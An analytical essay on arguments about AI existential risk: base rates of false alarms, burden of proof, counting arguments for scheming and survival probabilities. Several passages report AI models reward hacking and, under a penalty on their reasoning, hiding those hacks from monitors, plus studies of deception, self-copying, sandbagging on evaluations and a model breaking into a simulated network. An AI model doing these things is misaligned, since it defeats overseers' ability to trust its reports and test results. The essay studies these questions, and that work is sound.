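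Our survival may still be some evidence that the risks were low, even though we could not have observed our own extinction. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have noticed any other result, but should still suspect that they missed on purpose. Philosophers disagree about how to calculate how much evidence, if any, our survival provides.

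Looking at smaller disasters avoids much of this problem, because they leave survivors who can record them. If major inventions often came close to killing everyone, we would expect a few to have killed a third of humanity by now. None has, which is better evidence for Cowen's side than the absence of extinctions. But it is weaker evidence about a technology that might do little damage until it did a great deal, which is how many people who worry about AI think a takeover would go.

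The list of species has a similar bias in the opposite direction. Whoever compiles it belongs to the latest species in the line, so the earlier ones will usually be extinct.

### Warnings about other technologies

Some sceptics cite past warnings rather than past inventions. Experts and campaigners have raised alarms about coffee, mobile phones, food additives and much else, and these sceptics infer that alarms about technology are usually false.

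Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases in which somebody had claimed that a government regulated a health or environmental risk that wasn't real. They found the cases by searching the literature and interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and checked them in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's report *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist.

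Only four of the 88 qualified:

- In 1976 the United States set out to vaccinate its whole population against a swine flu that never spread.
- In 1977 it required a warning label on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people.
- It was slow to permit food irradiation, which kills germs in food.
- In 1971 it had farmers plant extra maize because officials expected a blight to destroy much of the crop, but the blight did far less damage than the year before.

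About a third of the 88 cases were real risks. Acid rain, for example, had damaged spruce and fir forests high in the mountains of the eastern United States. In another third, the science was still unsettled. The rest included cases where no government had acted and cases where critics had looked at one possible harm and overlooked another.

*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) first published the count. *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) criticized how the cases were sorted. Cox thought the criteria could make even a non-existent risk "real", for instance by treating regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. If Cox is right, some of the "real risks" may be false alarms. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other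 researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but they stand by the main result.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a base rate. Most of the 88 cases came from four works, so the study mainly tests those works' lists and can't show what share of all warnings are false. The definition also leaves out alarms that governments rightly ignored, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. That makes sense in a study of regulation, but an estimate of how often warnings are wrong should include such alarms.

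Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false alarms are rare compared with warnings that governments wrongly ignored. Most of the other chapters describe ignored warnings, about hazards such as leaded petrol and mercury poisoning, but the European Environment Agency chose those topics for their lessons, on the advice of its editors and advisers. Comparing them with the results of a search for false alarms therefore can't show which is more common. To find out, researchers would have to list every serious warning made in, say, 1970 and check what became of each.

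The study is still a reason to distrust the lists of false alarms that sceptics cite, but it doesn't show that warnings about technology are usually true.

### Warnings about earlier AI systems

There have been false alarms about AI too. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, partly for fear that people would use it to produce disinformation. It released the model that November, and little harm followed. Alexander has described how sceptics extend this argument to AI in general. They say that people feared systems trained with 10²³ calculations, then systems trained with ten times as many, and that both turned out to be safe. Those people now fear systems ten times larger again, and the sceptics conclude that everyone should have learned to ignore their warnings.

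Alexander replied that we would see a series of false alarms even if the worriers were right. If a patient is given rising doses of an experimental drug and nobody knows which dose is toxic, a careful doctor will worry before every increase, and every worry but the last will prove unfounded. Similarly, people who guessed each year that Fidel Castro would die were wrong for decades, until he died in 2016.

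Some readers objected that these examples assume what Alexander needed to show. Everyone dies, and any drug is poisonous in a large enough dose, but the two sides disagree about whether AI ever becomes dangerous, however large it gets. The objection is a good one. To see how much of Alexander's reply still holds, suppose someone gives a 50% chance that at least one of the next ten generations of AI will be dangerous, with each generation equally likely to be the first dangerous one.

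| Safe generations so far | Chance that any of the ten will be dangerous | Chance that the next one will be |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 33% | 7% |
| 9 | 9% | 9% |

The sceptics are right that each safe generation is evidence against the danger, so the middle column falls. But Alexander is also right that the next system may be no safer as a result, and the last column rises. Under the rule of succession, the chance of harm from the next system would fall with every safe one, because the rule treats the systems as repeated trials of the same kind, whereas Alexander treats each system as a higher dose than the last.

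Neither picture fits completely. Larger systems can do more, which makes them like larger doses, but people may also learn from each generation how to control the next. What the worriers said also matters. Someone who wrongly predicted disaster from a system of a particular size deserves some distrust. Those who said only that systems would eventually become dangerous have not yet been wrong, but their warning is too vague to deserve much credit.

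### A network that held until it didn't

A test of hacking ability in late 2026 showed that one model's failures can be a poor guide to how the next model will do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with help from a security firm and a design review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no deliberately planted weak point for models to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to take over the network, while two later OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed.

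Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4, and the median cost from $429 to $168. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold for "a lot longer".

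If GPT-5.6 Sol had failed a task on all ten attempts, the rule of succession would give it a 1 in 12 chance on the next. That is a sensible estimate for Sol, but it would have been far too low for GPT-6 Astra. Sol's failures didn't show how much better its successor would be.

Better measurements can give more warning. An earlier AISI network, The Last Ones, required a 32-step attack. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had never finished but got through 16 steps on average. Anyone who counted only completed attacks would have missed that progress.

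Other tests showed a less abrupt change between the OpenAI models. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, the success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra. On hard challenges it rose from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite", but it would be unwise to assume that the next model won't solve any.

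The Zero Energy result is much weaker evidence about catastrophe. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The test measured the models' ability to break into a network when told to, and was not designed to find out whether they would do so against their developers' wishes.

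## No proof of danger: evidence and the burden of proof

Nobody has shown that an AI system could kill everyone, let alone that one would. Alexander's third guess at Cowen's missing premise was that if you can't prove something, you have to treat its chance as zero.

Logicians call it an *argument from ignorance* to conclude that a claim is false because nobody has proved it. This reasoning leads to a contradiction when applied to both sides. Nobody has proved that advanced AI will be dangerous or that it will be safe, so the chance of each would have to be zero. In practice, people apply the reasoning only to the claim they already doubt.

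### When missing evidence counts

Failing to find something can be a very good reason to think it isn't there. If you look out of the window and see no elephant in the garden, there is no elephant, but there may still be hundreds of ticks, because you couldn't see a tick from the window. A lack of evidence for a danger counts against it to the degree that a search would have found evidence if the danger were real.

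Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger exists, and a search would find it nine times out of ten if it did. In 1,000 such cases, the danger exists in 100. The search finds it in 90 of those, so if it finds nothing, 10 dangerous cases and 900 safe ones remain, and the estimate falls to about 1%. A search that would find the danger only one time in ten leaves 90 dangerous cases, and the estimate falls to about 9%. If nobody searches, it stays at 10%.

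The same rule applies to people who worry about AI. If they would think disaster more likely after an AI failed a safety test, they must think it less likely after the AI passes, though the change may be much smaller.

### "No evidence" of a spreading virus

Alexander took his main example from the start of the coronavirus pandemic. In January 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) said there was no evidence that the virus passed from person to person. In Alexander's telling on Astral Codex Ten, doctors searched the literature, found that nobody had studied the question, and told people to relax. When someone asked for evidence that the virus *couldn't* spread, the doctors said they didn't need any, because that was the null hypothesis (the default claim that a statistical test can reject). They then opposed quarantines, and the virus turned out to spread very well.

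Alexander was caricaturing the WHO. It was passing on the preliminary findings of Chinese investigators, who had looked at a few dozen patients and found no *clear* evidence of spread between people, and one of its officials told reporters the same day that limited spread was possible. The investigators' search was small and hurried, and there was already reason to suspect such spread, since the related viruses that cause SARS and MERS both pass between people.

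A few weeks later, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention gave a purer example by insisting that the virus was not spreading locally in many parts of the country. Until then, the United States had allowed tests only for travellers and contacts of confirmed cases. Someone who had caught the virus from a stranger on a bus did not qualify, so the tests could hardly have found local spread, however much there was. Lanard and Sandman (2020), who advise on how to talk to the public about risk, called the agency's assurance "close to dishonest" in *Quick Risk Communication Notes on CDC's February 29 COVID-19 Presser*.

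The same phrase could also mislead in the opposite direction. That spring the WHO announced that there was no evidence that people who had recovered were immune, although many scientists thought immunity likely. Anyone who took "no evidence" to mean "no" would have underestimated the danger in January and been too pessimistic about immunity in spring.

In an earlier post, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Breaking an Addiction To False Certainty*, Alexander complained that science communicators use "no evidence" for two nearly opposite kinds of claims, those that are very plausible but unchecked and those that researchers have solid evidence against. He still suspects that a drug doesn't cure cancer if there is no evidence that it does, because most things don't cure cancer. That inference relies on a base rate, and in the case of AI people also disagree about the base rate.

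### A search that got worse

A search can also become less reliable without the searchers noticing. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of *reward hacking*, earning a high score by a shortcut such as altering the test a program has to pass. In October 2026, Google described a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning.

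The results, from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), appear in a long quotation in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, the model's use of hacking-related words fell by 61%, so anyone who read only its reasoning would have thought the problem was going away. But signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model went on mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably made the model mention them less often.

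Suppose one solution in ten is a hack, and honest solutions never contain suspicious reasoning. A solution with clean reasoning would then have had about a 1.2% chance of being a hack at the start of the run, and a 3.9% chance by the end. Clean reasoning was still evidence of honest work, but much weaker evidence than before.

This was a single small run, and it doesn't show that the model meant to hide anything, since training may have favoured text that left the hacks out. Google also found the silent hacks by looking at the solutions, but a developer trying to find out what an AI will do once it has far more power has no finished solutions to check.

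### Narayanan and Kapoor on the numbers

Sceptics can put the burden of proof on people who worry about AI without committing the fallacy. The most careful attempt is Narayanan and Kapoor's (2024) *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The two computer scientists, who deny that AI has a suitable reference class, argued that governments should not act on anybody's estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They wrote that if they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, you would ask for their evidence, and they thought people had forgotten to ask when the subject was AI.

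Forecasters can justify a probability with past cases, as car insurers do. Insurers have to choose which drivers to compare you with, but this choice might change their estimates by only 20% or so. Political events are harder to forecast, but people wondering in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro could look at other failed negotiations, or at countries that had pulled out of international agreements. For AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animals, the Industrial Revolution and fatal accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor thought we can learn nothing from these about whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

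A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact big enough to threaten civilization, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate the frequency of large ones from them. They can also use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor saw no prospect of a similar theory for AI, where the unknowns are about technology and government rather than physics.

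They concluded that forecasts of extinction from AI are "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. A quarter of its AI experts put the risk by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. The participants had months to argue and could earn money by persuading each other, yet few changed their minds. The reasons participants wrote down were ones anybody might come up with. One was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet, because computers run better in the cold.

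Narayanan and Kapoor didn't think a good track record could show that these estimates were reliable. They imagined two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it takes about a hundred million forecasts before we can be confident that the better forecaster will be ahead on one standard scoring system, and about a trillion on another. They argued that somebody could therefore exaggerate rare dangers ten-thousandfold without ever being found out. But under the first system, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, which they thought would push unsure forecasters towards the top of their range. They also suspected that AI research, AI safety and forecasting all attract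 people who already find AI alarming or at least enormously powerful.

The calculation is right for their example, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one they drew. When probabilities are evenly spread, only one event in a hundred is rare enough for the two forecasters to disagree about, so the difference between them takes a long time to show. A test made up entirely of rare events would be much quicker. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events that are really one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if 1% were right, there would be only about a 5% chance of that. Testers can therefore catch people who habitually exaggerate rare risks, but they can't show that someone who does well on such questions would also forecast human extinction well.

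The pull towards the top of the range is not clearly a distortion either. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should report the ordinary average, about 0.5%, even though that looks like siding with the pessimists. For a single event, this average is the correct probability, as with the jars of mushrooms from two woods.

Their objections about past cases and theory are much harder to answer, but they apply equally to low estimates. The superforecasters had no better method for arriving at 0.38% than the experts had for 3%.

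### What a burden of proof can settle

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that stops companies from releasing models that anyone can download and modify, for example, owes an explanation to everyone who would have benefited. People who want such restrictions usually justify them with high estimates of the risk, so Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on those people to defend the estimates. For this reason, the two discussed why forecasters might overestimate the risk and deliberately left out why forecasters might underestimate it. They added that low estimates would need the same scrutiny if anyone used them to justify restrictions.

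This is a reasonable political principle, and it is compatible with almost any estimate of how likely the danger is. A juror who thinks the defendant is 80% likely to be guilty should vote to acquit. The acquittal doesn't lower that probability, and the defendant's neighbours may sensibly keep locking their doors. In the United States, a company has to show that a new drug is safe before selling it, whereas the government has to show that a dietary supplement is *unsafe* before banning it. Someone who infers "the risk is low" from "the worriers have not met their burden" makes the same mistake as someone who thinks a pill becomes safer when its maker relabels it as a supplement.

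Narayanan and Kapoor mostly avoid the safe-uncertainty fallacy. They said governments should not do nothing, and they favoured policies that would help across a wide range of risk levels. But they also wrote that restricting AI development was unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast of the kind their essay argues nobody can make. A reader commented that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader agreed that policies should be worth having even if the risk is negligible, and asked whether they shouldn't also be worth having if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor promised to defend their claim about restrictions in a later essay, but any defence would have to meet the standard they apply to other people's forecasts of existential risk.

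Another reader pointed out a problem for both sides. To choose a policy, a government has to know how much the policy would change the risk. With asteroids, we can calculate the danger if nobody acts and then estimate how much a deflection mission would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because it exists only if people build it, and companies work on keeping it under control partly because customers want products that follow instructions. When two people give AI catastrophe a 10% chance, one may be assuming that governments will step in and the other that they won't.

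The principle about freedom also leaves open whose freedom is at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor saw the restriction as the imposition on people who might object. People worried about AI would say that a company building something that might kill everyone is also imposing on people, very few of whom have agreed to it. Liberal states require the operators of nuclear power stations to demonstrate safety in advance. Most people would accept that anyone who imposes a serious burden on others should justify it, so the two sides disagree about whether a risk nobody can measure counts as a serious burden.

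Forecasters complained instead that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts in words. "Negligible" and Cowen's "distant" are both forecasts. On 28 January 2022 President Biden called a Russian invasion of Ukraine "a distinct possibility", which could stand for a wide range of probabilities. Forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance at 34% in mid-December, 45% on the day Biden spoke, and 70% by 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. Anyone could see from the numbers how fast opinion was moving. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of this, since they think forecasting works fairly well for geopolitics, where events soon show who was right.

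### Cowen's request for a model

Cowen puts the burden of proof on the worriers. In a May 2023 podcast, he asked them for a more convincing case. He said that people who worry about climate change or Covid can point to models that others can inspect and test against data, but that nobody had produced such a model in some twenty years of serious talk about AI and existential risk. He said he didn't want to dismiss any idea, and he invited the worriers to join "the discourse of science". He complained that they instead wrote very long pieces online that piled argument on argument and made people anxious.

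Cowen's claim that there was no model surprised worriers, who could think of several. Ajeya Cotra had estimated when computers would be powerful enough for AI to transform the world, and Tom Davidson had modelled how quickly the change would then happen. Others conceded that these models end with a transformed economy, not with anybody's death. To argue that AI could kill people, worriers could offer simple game theory arguments about a powerful agent with the wrong goals, and Joseph Carlsmith's six-step argument, which Bates had turned into a simulation the year before. Cowen was therefore wrong that there was no model at all, but right that there was nothing like a climate model, which scientists can check against a century of temperatures. Carlsmith's argument depends on probabilities that people have to estimate by judgement.

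A model of that kind is still useful because it lets critics see which step they reject. But writing the argument as a formula doesn't change how likely the danger is. The lack of a tested model is evidence against the danger only if we would expect a real danger to have one by now. People in 1450 had no model of the coming wars of religion, and Cowen himself thinks nobody can foresee the results of a technology this big, so on his view of history we wouldn't expect a tested model even of a real danger.

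His request for data is stronger than his request for models. People who worry about AI say that training can give systems aims their developers didn't choose, and that such systems may deceive people or resist being switched off. Researchers can look for such aims and behavior in existing systems.

### What the experiments have found so far

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 such studies. They listed eight properties that an AI might need to escape human control, including strategic deception, self-preservation, the ability to copy itself to other computers, and awareness of its own situation. For each study, three of the researchers separately judged whether the experiment measured the property it was supposed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold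 outside the laboratory. They settled differences by majority vote.

The overall verdict was that loss of control is "weakly plausible". This grade means that the studies lean towards the danger but have serious weaknesses; it is not a probability. Six of the eight properties got this grade. Deception had the most support, with four usable assessments in favour and one against, but in most of the experiments the researchers had prompted or strongly steered the model towards deceiving. The two available studies of self-copying contradicted each other. The evidence on situational awareness leaned against the property, and the study that pointed most firmly that way was the best designed in the collection.

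Someone seeking reassurance can fairly point out that years of searching have not produced one strong demonstration of danger. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results, yet they found weak support at best. Three of the six researchers, including Uuk, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so they had no obvious motive to play down the evidence.

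But these studies could hardly have produced a strong demonstration. None of them scored well on whether its results would hold in the real world, and Uuk and colleagues doubt that studies of the most dangerous properties ever can, because responsible researchers won't give an AI a real chance to escape. The studies also cover only models released up to mid-2025, and within a single generation OpenAI's models went from never taking over AISI's Zero Energy network to taking it over every time. The lack of proof should therefore lower a person's credence that AI models are dangerous a little, and more for the models of 2025 than for later ones.

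### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide what to do about AI while the evidence about its risks is incomplete, because AI changes quickly and good evidence arrives slowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may impose rules that turn out to be useless, but if they wait for proof, the harm may come first.

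Whether to act before there is proof is an old dilemma, but it is worse for some dangers than for others. Governments took decades too long to ban leaded petrol, but they could still ban it once the proof came. Conclusive evidence of an existential danger might come only with the catastrophe itself. A rule requiring proof before action would then never permit any action, whether the true risk was 50% or one in a billion.

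In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, partly because he wanted rules based on empirical analysis of what AI systems can do. Many people in industry and academia were likewise calling for "evidence-based AI policy". Stephen Casper and colleagues objected in 2025 that a high standard of evidence is not neutral. Developers hold much of the relevant information and need not share it, so a government that waits for strong evidence may be waiting for something only the companies could provide. Tobacco companies had spent years calling for more research to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues thought the first rules should produce evidence, for example through independent risk assessments and compulsory incident reports.

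Reporting rules are a good but incomplete answer to the dilemma. They are far less burdensome than a ban, so they need less justification, and a sceptic who keeps asking for evidence can hardly object to collecting it. Uuk and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their weak grades, recommending more investment in testing rather than dismissal or alarm. But reporting rules don't settle what a government should do if the evidence is still ambiguous when the next generation of models is ready.

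### When a developer cannot rule a danger out

Some developers have reversed the burden of proof for themselves. Under a policy it had published in advance, Anthropic must apply its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards to any model that could substantially help people with modest technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the company measured how much the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons, had experts probe it, and tested it on tasks such as evading the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. In its *System card* (2025), Anthropic reported only that it could not rule out that the model could give such help. It released the model with the ASL-3 safeguards, including filters against dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model.

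OpenAI did something similar that July with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose to treat it as highly capable in biology.

Anthropic's statement that it couldn't rule out the danger from Opus 4 was evidence of danger because the company had been able to rule it out for earlier models, which did too badly on the tests. Opus 4 did well enough that the same tests could no longer rule the danger out, so the company lost a reason for confidence that it used to have. Without such a change, "we can't rule it out" would justify any precaution against anything, since nobody can completely rule out that a spreadsheet program will help a terrorist.

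The safeguards also caused fairly little disruption. Anthropic still released the model, and most customers never noticed the filters. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept all of this, because they said that forecasts might be useful to companies and were arguing only about public policy. Cancelling a model would require a much stronger case, and neither company has said that being unable to rule out extinction would be enough.

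By 2026 developers were also examining how reliable their own tests for danger were. In its October safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google described testing whether the model could help with weapons, then considered whether it could tell that it was being tested and might be doing badly on purpose. Google also had outsiders run their own tests, and it stated the key assumptions behind its assessment of the risk of losing control. Checks like these affect how much weight a clean result deserves. If a model can recognize a test and hold back, its failure to show a dangerous ability is very weak evidence that it lacks that ability.

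These policies shift the burden only for dangers already listed. According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company identifies the main *foreseeable* ways a model could cause severe harm, works out the minimum capabilities each would require, and tests for them. There is no threshold or test for a danger nobody has foreseen, so the developer will find no evidence of it and will release the model as if the danger did not exist.

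## The reverse error: treating uncertainty as evidence of doom

Some people start from the same ignorance and reach the opposite conclusion:

> Nobody can predict how this will turn out.
>
> So it will end in catastrophe.

Treating uncertainty as evidence of doom is as bad as the safe-uncertainty fallacy. A family that can't identify a mushroom may be wise to leave it alone, but their ignorance isn't evidence that it's poisonous.

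One reader of the exchange between Cowen and his critics pointed out that radical uncertainty about AI should make the optimists more pessimistic and Yudkowsky more optimistic. Someone who is 99% sure of doom can't also claim to have no idea what will happen.

Hardly anyone explicitly commits the reverse error. Like Cowen, people who seem to commit it usually have a further premise, and their argument is only as good as that premise.

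### Most arrangements of matter

In his reply to Cowen's post, Zvi Mowshowitz thought Cowen was assuming that things work out in most scenarios and that doom would require a special, unlikely story. Mowshowitz assumed instead that good futures require the special story. He argued that if we are truly agnostic, we should consider most possible arrangements of matter, or most possible minds and the values they might have, and that hardly any of these contain anything we care about.

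Taken alone, this argument would also have implied, in 1440, that the printing press would leave Europe without a living person, because hardly any possible arrangements of matter contain one. That prediction would have been wrong because the Europe of 1441 developed from the Europe of 1440 and was not picked at random from everything that physics allows.

A count like this can still matter. Ten books can stand on a shelf in 3,628,800 different orders, only one of which is alphabetical. If a librarian rearranged them, they are probably in alphabetical order, but if a child sorted them by colour, they almost certainly aren't. The number of possible orders is the same in both cases, and it is useful evidence only if you know that the person arranging the books didn't care about the alphabet.

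Mowshowitz did supply a premise of this kind. He wrote that Earth suits people because human intelligence has been shaping it to suit them, with no other intelligence working against it. He argued that a system that was smarter and faster than people, and could copy itself, would soon take control and shape the world to fit its own goals. He was sure that somebody would give such a system ambitious goals, since people were already building tools to turn GPT into an autonomous agent.

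This is a forecast that doesn't depend on ignorance. A critic can deny that AI would take control, or that its goals would leave no room for people. Mowshowitz considered catastrophe the natural default but put its probability below 99%. His remark about arrangements of matter is relevant only once someone accepts the forecast. If the AI is like the child with the books, hardly any of the worlds it might make would suit us.

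### Most goals

Some people use counting to argue that training will give an AI bad goals. Joseph Carlsmith described one such argument in a report on *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. According to this argument, an AI that behaves well for honest reasons must have a fairly specific goal, close to what its trainers reward, but an AI with almost any long-term goal could work out that behaving well for now would help it later. Many more goals would therefore lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour, so training would probably produce a schemer.

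Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn, because there are far more ways to *overfit*, or get the training examples right but fail on new ones, than to get both right. In one experiment, researchers built a network to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the network was trained on only 992 of the pairs. It could have got all 992 right and given any answers to the other 99,999,008. There are 19,999^99,999,008 ways to do that, and the share of them that get even half of the new pairs right is so small that Belrose and Pope's software rounded it to zero. Yet networks do learn to add pairs of numbers they weren't trained on.

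This happens even though bad networks are possible. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some that were nearly perfect on the training examples but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training passed close to many of these bad networks and still ended at a network that scored 98.5%.

Belrose and Pope blamed the principle of indifference, which gives different answers depending on how one divides the possibilities. They concluded that scheming had perhaps a 0.1% chance of arising on its own.

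Belrose and Pope's parody works against the simple count, but it doesn't justify their figure of 0.1%, because refuting an argument for scheming only returns a person to the credence they would have had without it. A figure that low needs evidence about training, and they offered some. For example, a network's outputs tend to change gradually as its inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it notices a subtle sign that it could misbehave without being caught.

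Carlsmith replied that he preferred a looser version of the argument, in which the many routes to scheming only make it a serious possibility until we know more. He gave the example of Bob, who ate out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If you know nothing about Bob's tastes, you should think it quite likely that he ate Chinese food. If you then learn that he played golf last week, although the city has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses, you know that counting venues would have misled you about his leisure, but you have learned little about where he ate. Similarly, the fact that networks don't overfit doesn't show that they won't scheme, unless the same thing prevents both.

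Carlsmith's reply is fair, but it gives little weight to the number of possibilities. He agreed that good evidence about Bob's tastes would quickly outweigh the number of restaurants, and that good evidence about what training favours would do the same for AI.

Others replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the possible settings of the numbers that training adjusts inside a network, since many different settings produce the same behaviour. Suppose a program is 20 binary digits long. A simple rule that takes up only 5 digits leaves the other 15 free, so 2¹⁵, or 32,768, different programs follow that rule, while only one program contains a given memorized list that takes up all 20 digits. If you count programs, you should expect simple rules, so counting no longer predicts that networks will fail to add.

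The two sides then disagreed about which goals are simple in this sense. One defender of the counting argument suggested that an instruction to pursue whatever goal is stored in a certain place is shorter than an instruction to be helpful. But scheming takes extra work, because a schemer has to keep track of both the truth and the story it is telling.

A critic in the same discussion asked what counting possibilities adds once some are more likely than others. If a coin has landed heads on 600 of 1,000 tosses, almost every possible value for its chance of landing heads is wrong, but you can still be confident that the true value is close to 60%.

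The critic also cited an experiment from 2023, in which Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to play a video game. The AI was supposed to collect a coin, but the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the AI learned to run to the right instead. When the researchers put the coin in random places in a few per cent of the training games, the AI learned to go for the coin. Nobody could have worked out by counting goals that training would produce the wrong one, or that such a small change would fix it. The experiment is an easy case, though, because anyone watching could see the AI miss the coin. An AI that was hiding its goal would be harder to correct.

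### Why selected outcomes can still be bad

The blogger SE Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares arguments about the vast number of possible minds to a creationist argument about proteins. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson criticizes one version of the creationist argument in *On two blog posts of Jerry Coyne*. In that version, the chance of hitting on a useful protein at random is at most about 1 in 10⁷⁷, and only about 10⁴⁰ organisms have ever lived, so evolution could never have found one. Aaronson answers that this ignores small changes, since evolution can start with a protein that already works and alter, say, five of its building blocks. Gyges's example is the human eye's proteins for seeing red and green, which are about 96% similar. A green one is very unlikely to arise from nothing but fairly easy to get from a red one.

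AI developers also build on earlier systems, train new ones on text that people wrote, and keep the changes that do well on tests. The next AI will therefore not be a random pick from all possible minds.

In a discussion below *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), its author makes a similar point about legs. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution repeatedly produces legs because they are useful. The author says we don't really know how hard it would be to design a training process that produced "don't kill us" as reliably, and distrusts anyone who confidently predicts that future AI will have good motives or bad ones.

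Selection produces whatever it rewards, which may not be what people wanted. Breeders deliberately selected bulldogs for flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe. Similarly, when Google penalized the wrong thing, a model learned to stop mentioning its shortcuts.

Gyges accepts that AI isn't inherently safe and that careless people could cause a disaster, but finds it hard to see how things could suddenly go very wrong as long as developers take fairly small steps. That reassurance depends on each step adding only a little to what the systems can do, and the jump in results on the Zero Energy network was not small.

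### Four ways to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, list ways in which humanity might survive:

- Scientific obstacles stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying us.
- People can reliably detect and disable any AI that wants to destroy us.

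Grossi's commentary on this paper uses these four safeguards in its calculation. Cappelen and colleagues compare them to four weighted coins, which humanity tosses one at a time until one lands heads. Humanity is destroyed only if all four land tails, so the chance of doom is the product of the four chances of tails.

Suppose someone who thinks alignment is the best hope gives technical limits a 10% chance of saving us, a ban 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%, each given that the earlier ones have failed. The chances of failure are then 90%, 80%, 50% and 60%, and the chance of doom is their product, 21.6%. The table shows this and the paper's other examples.

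| | Technical limits | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist gives each safeguard nine times the chance of working that the pessimist does, and the pessimist's estimate of the probability of doom is 6,561 times the optimist's. These estimates aren't comparable with forecasts of extinction by 2100, because the paper covers a few thousand years and its definition of doom includes a drastic fall in population and a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices.

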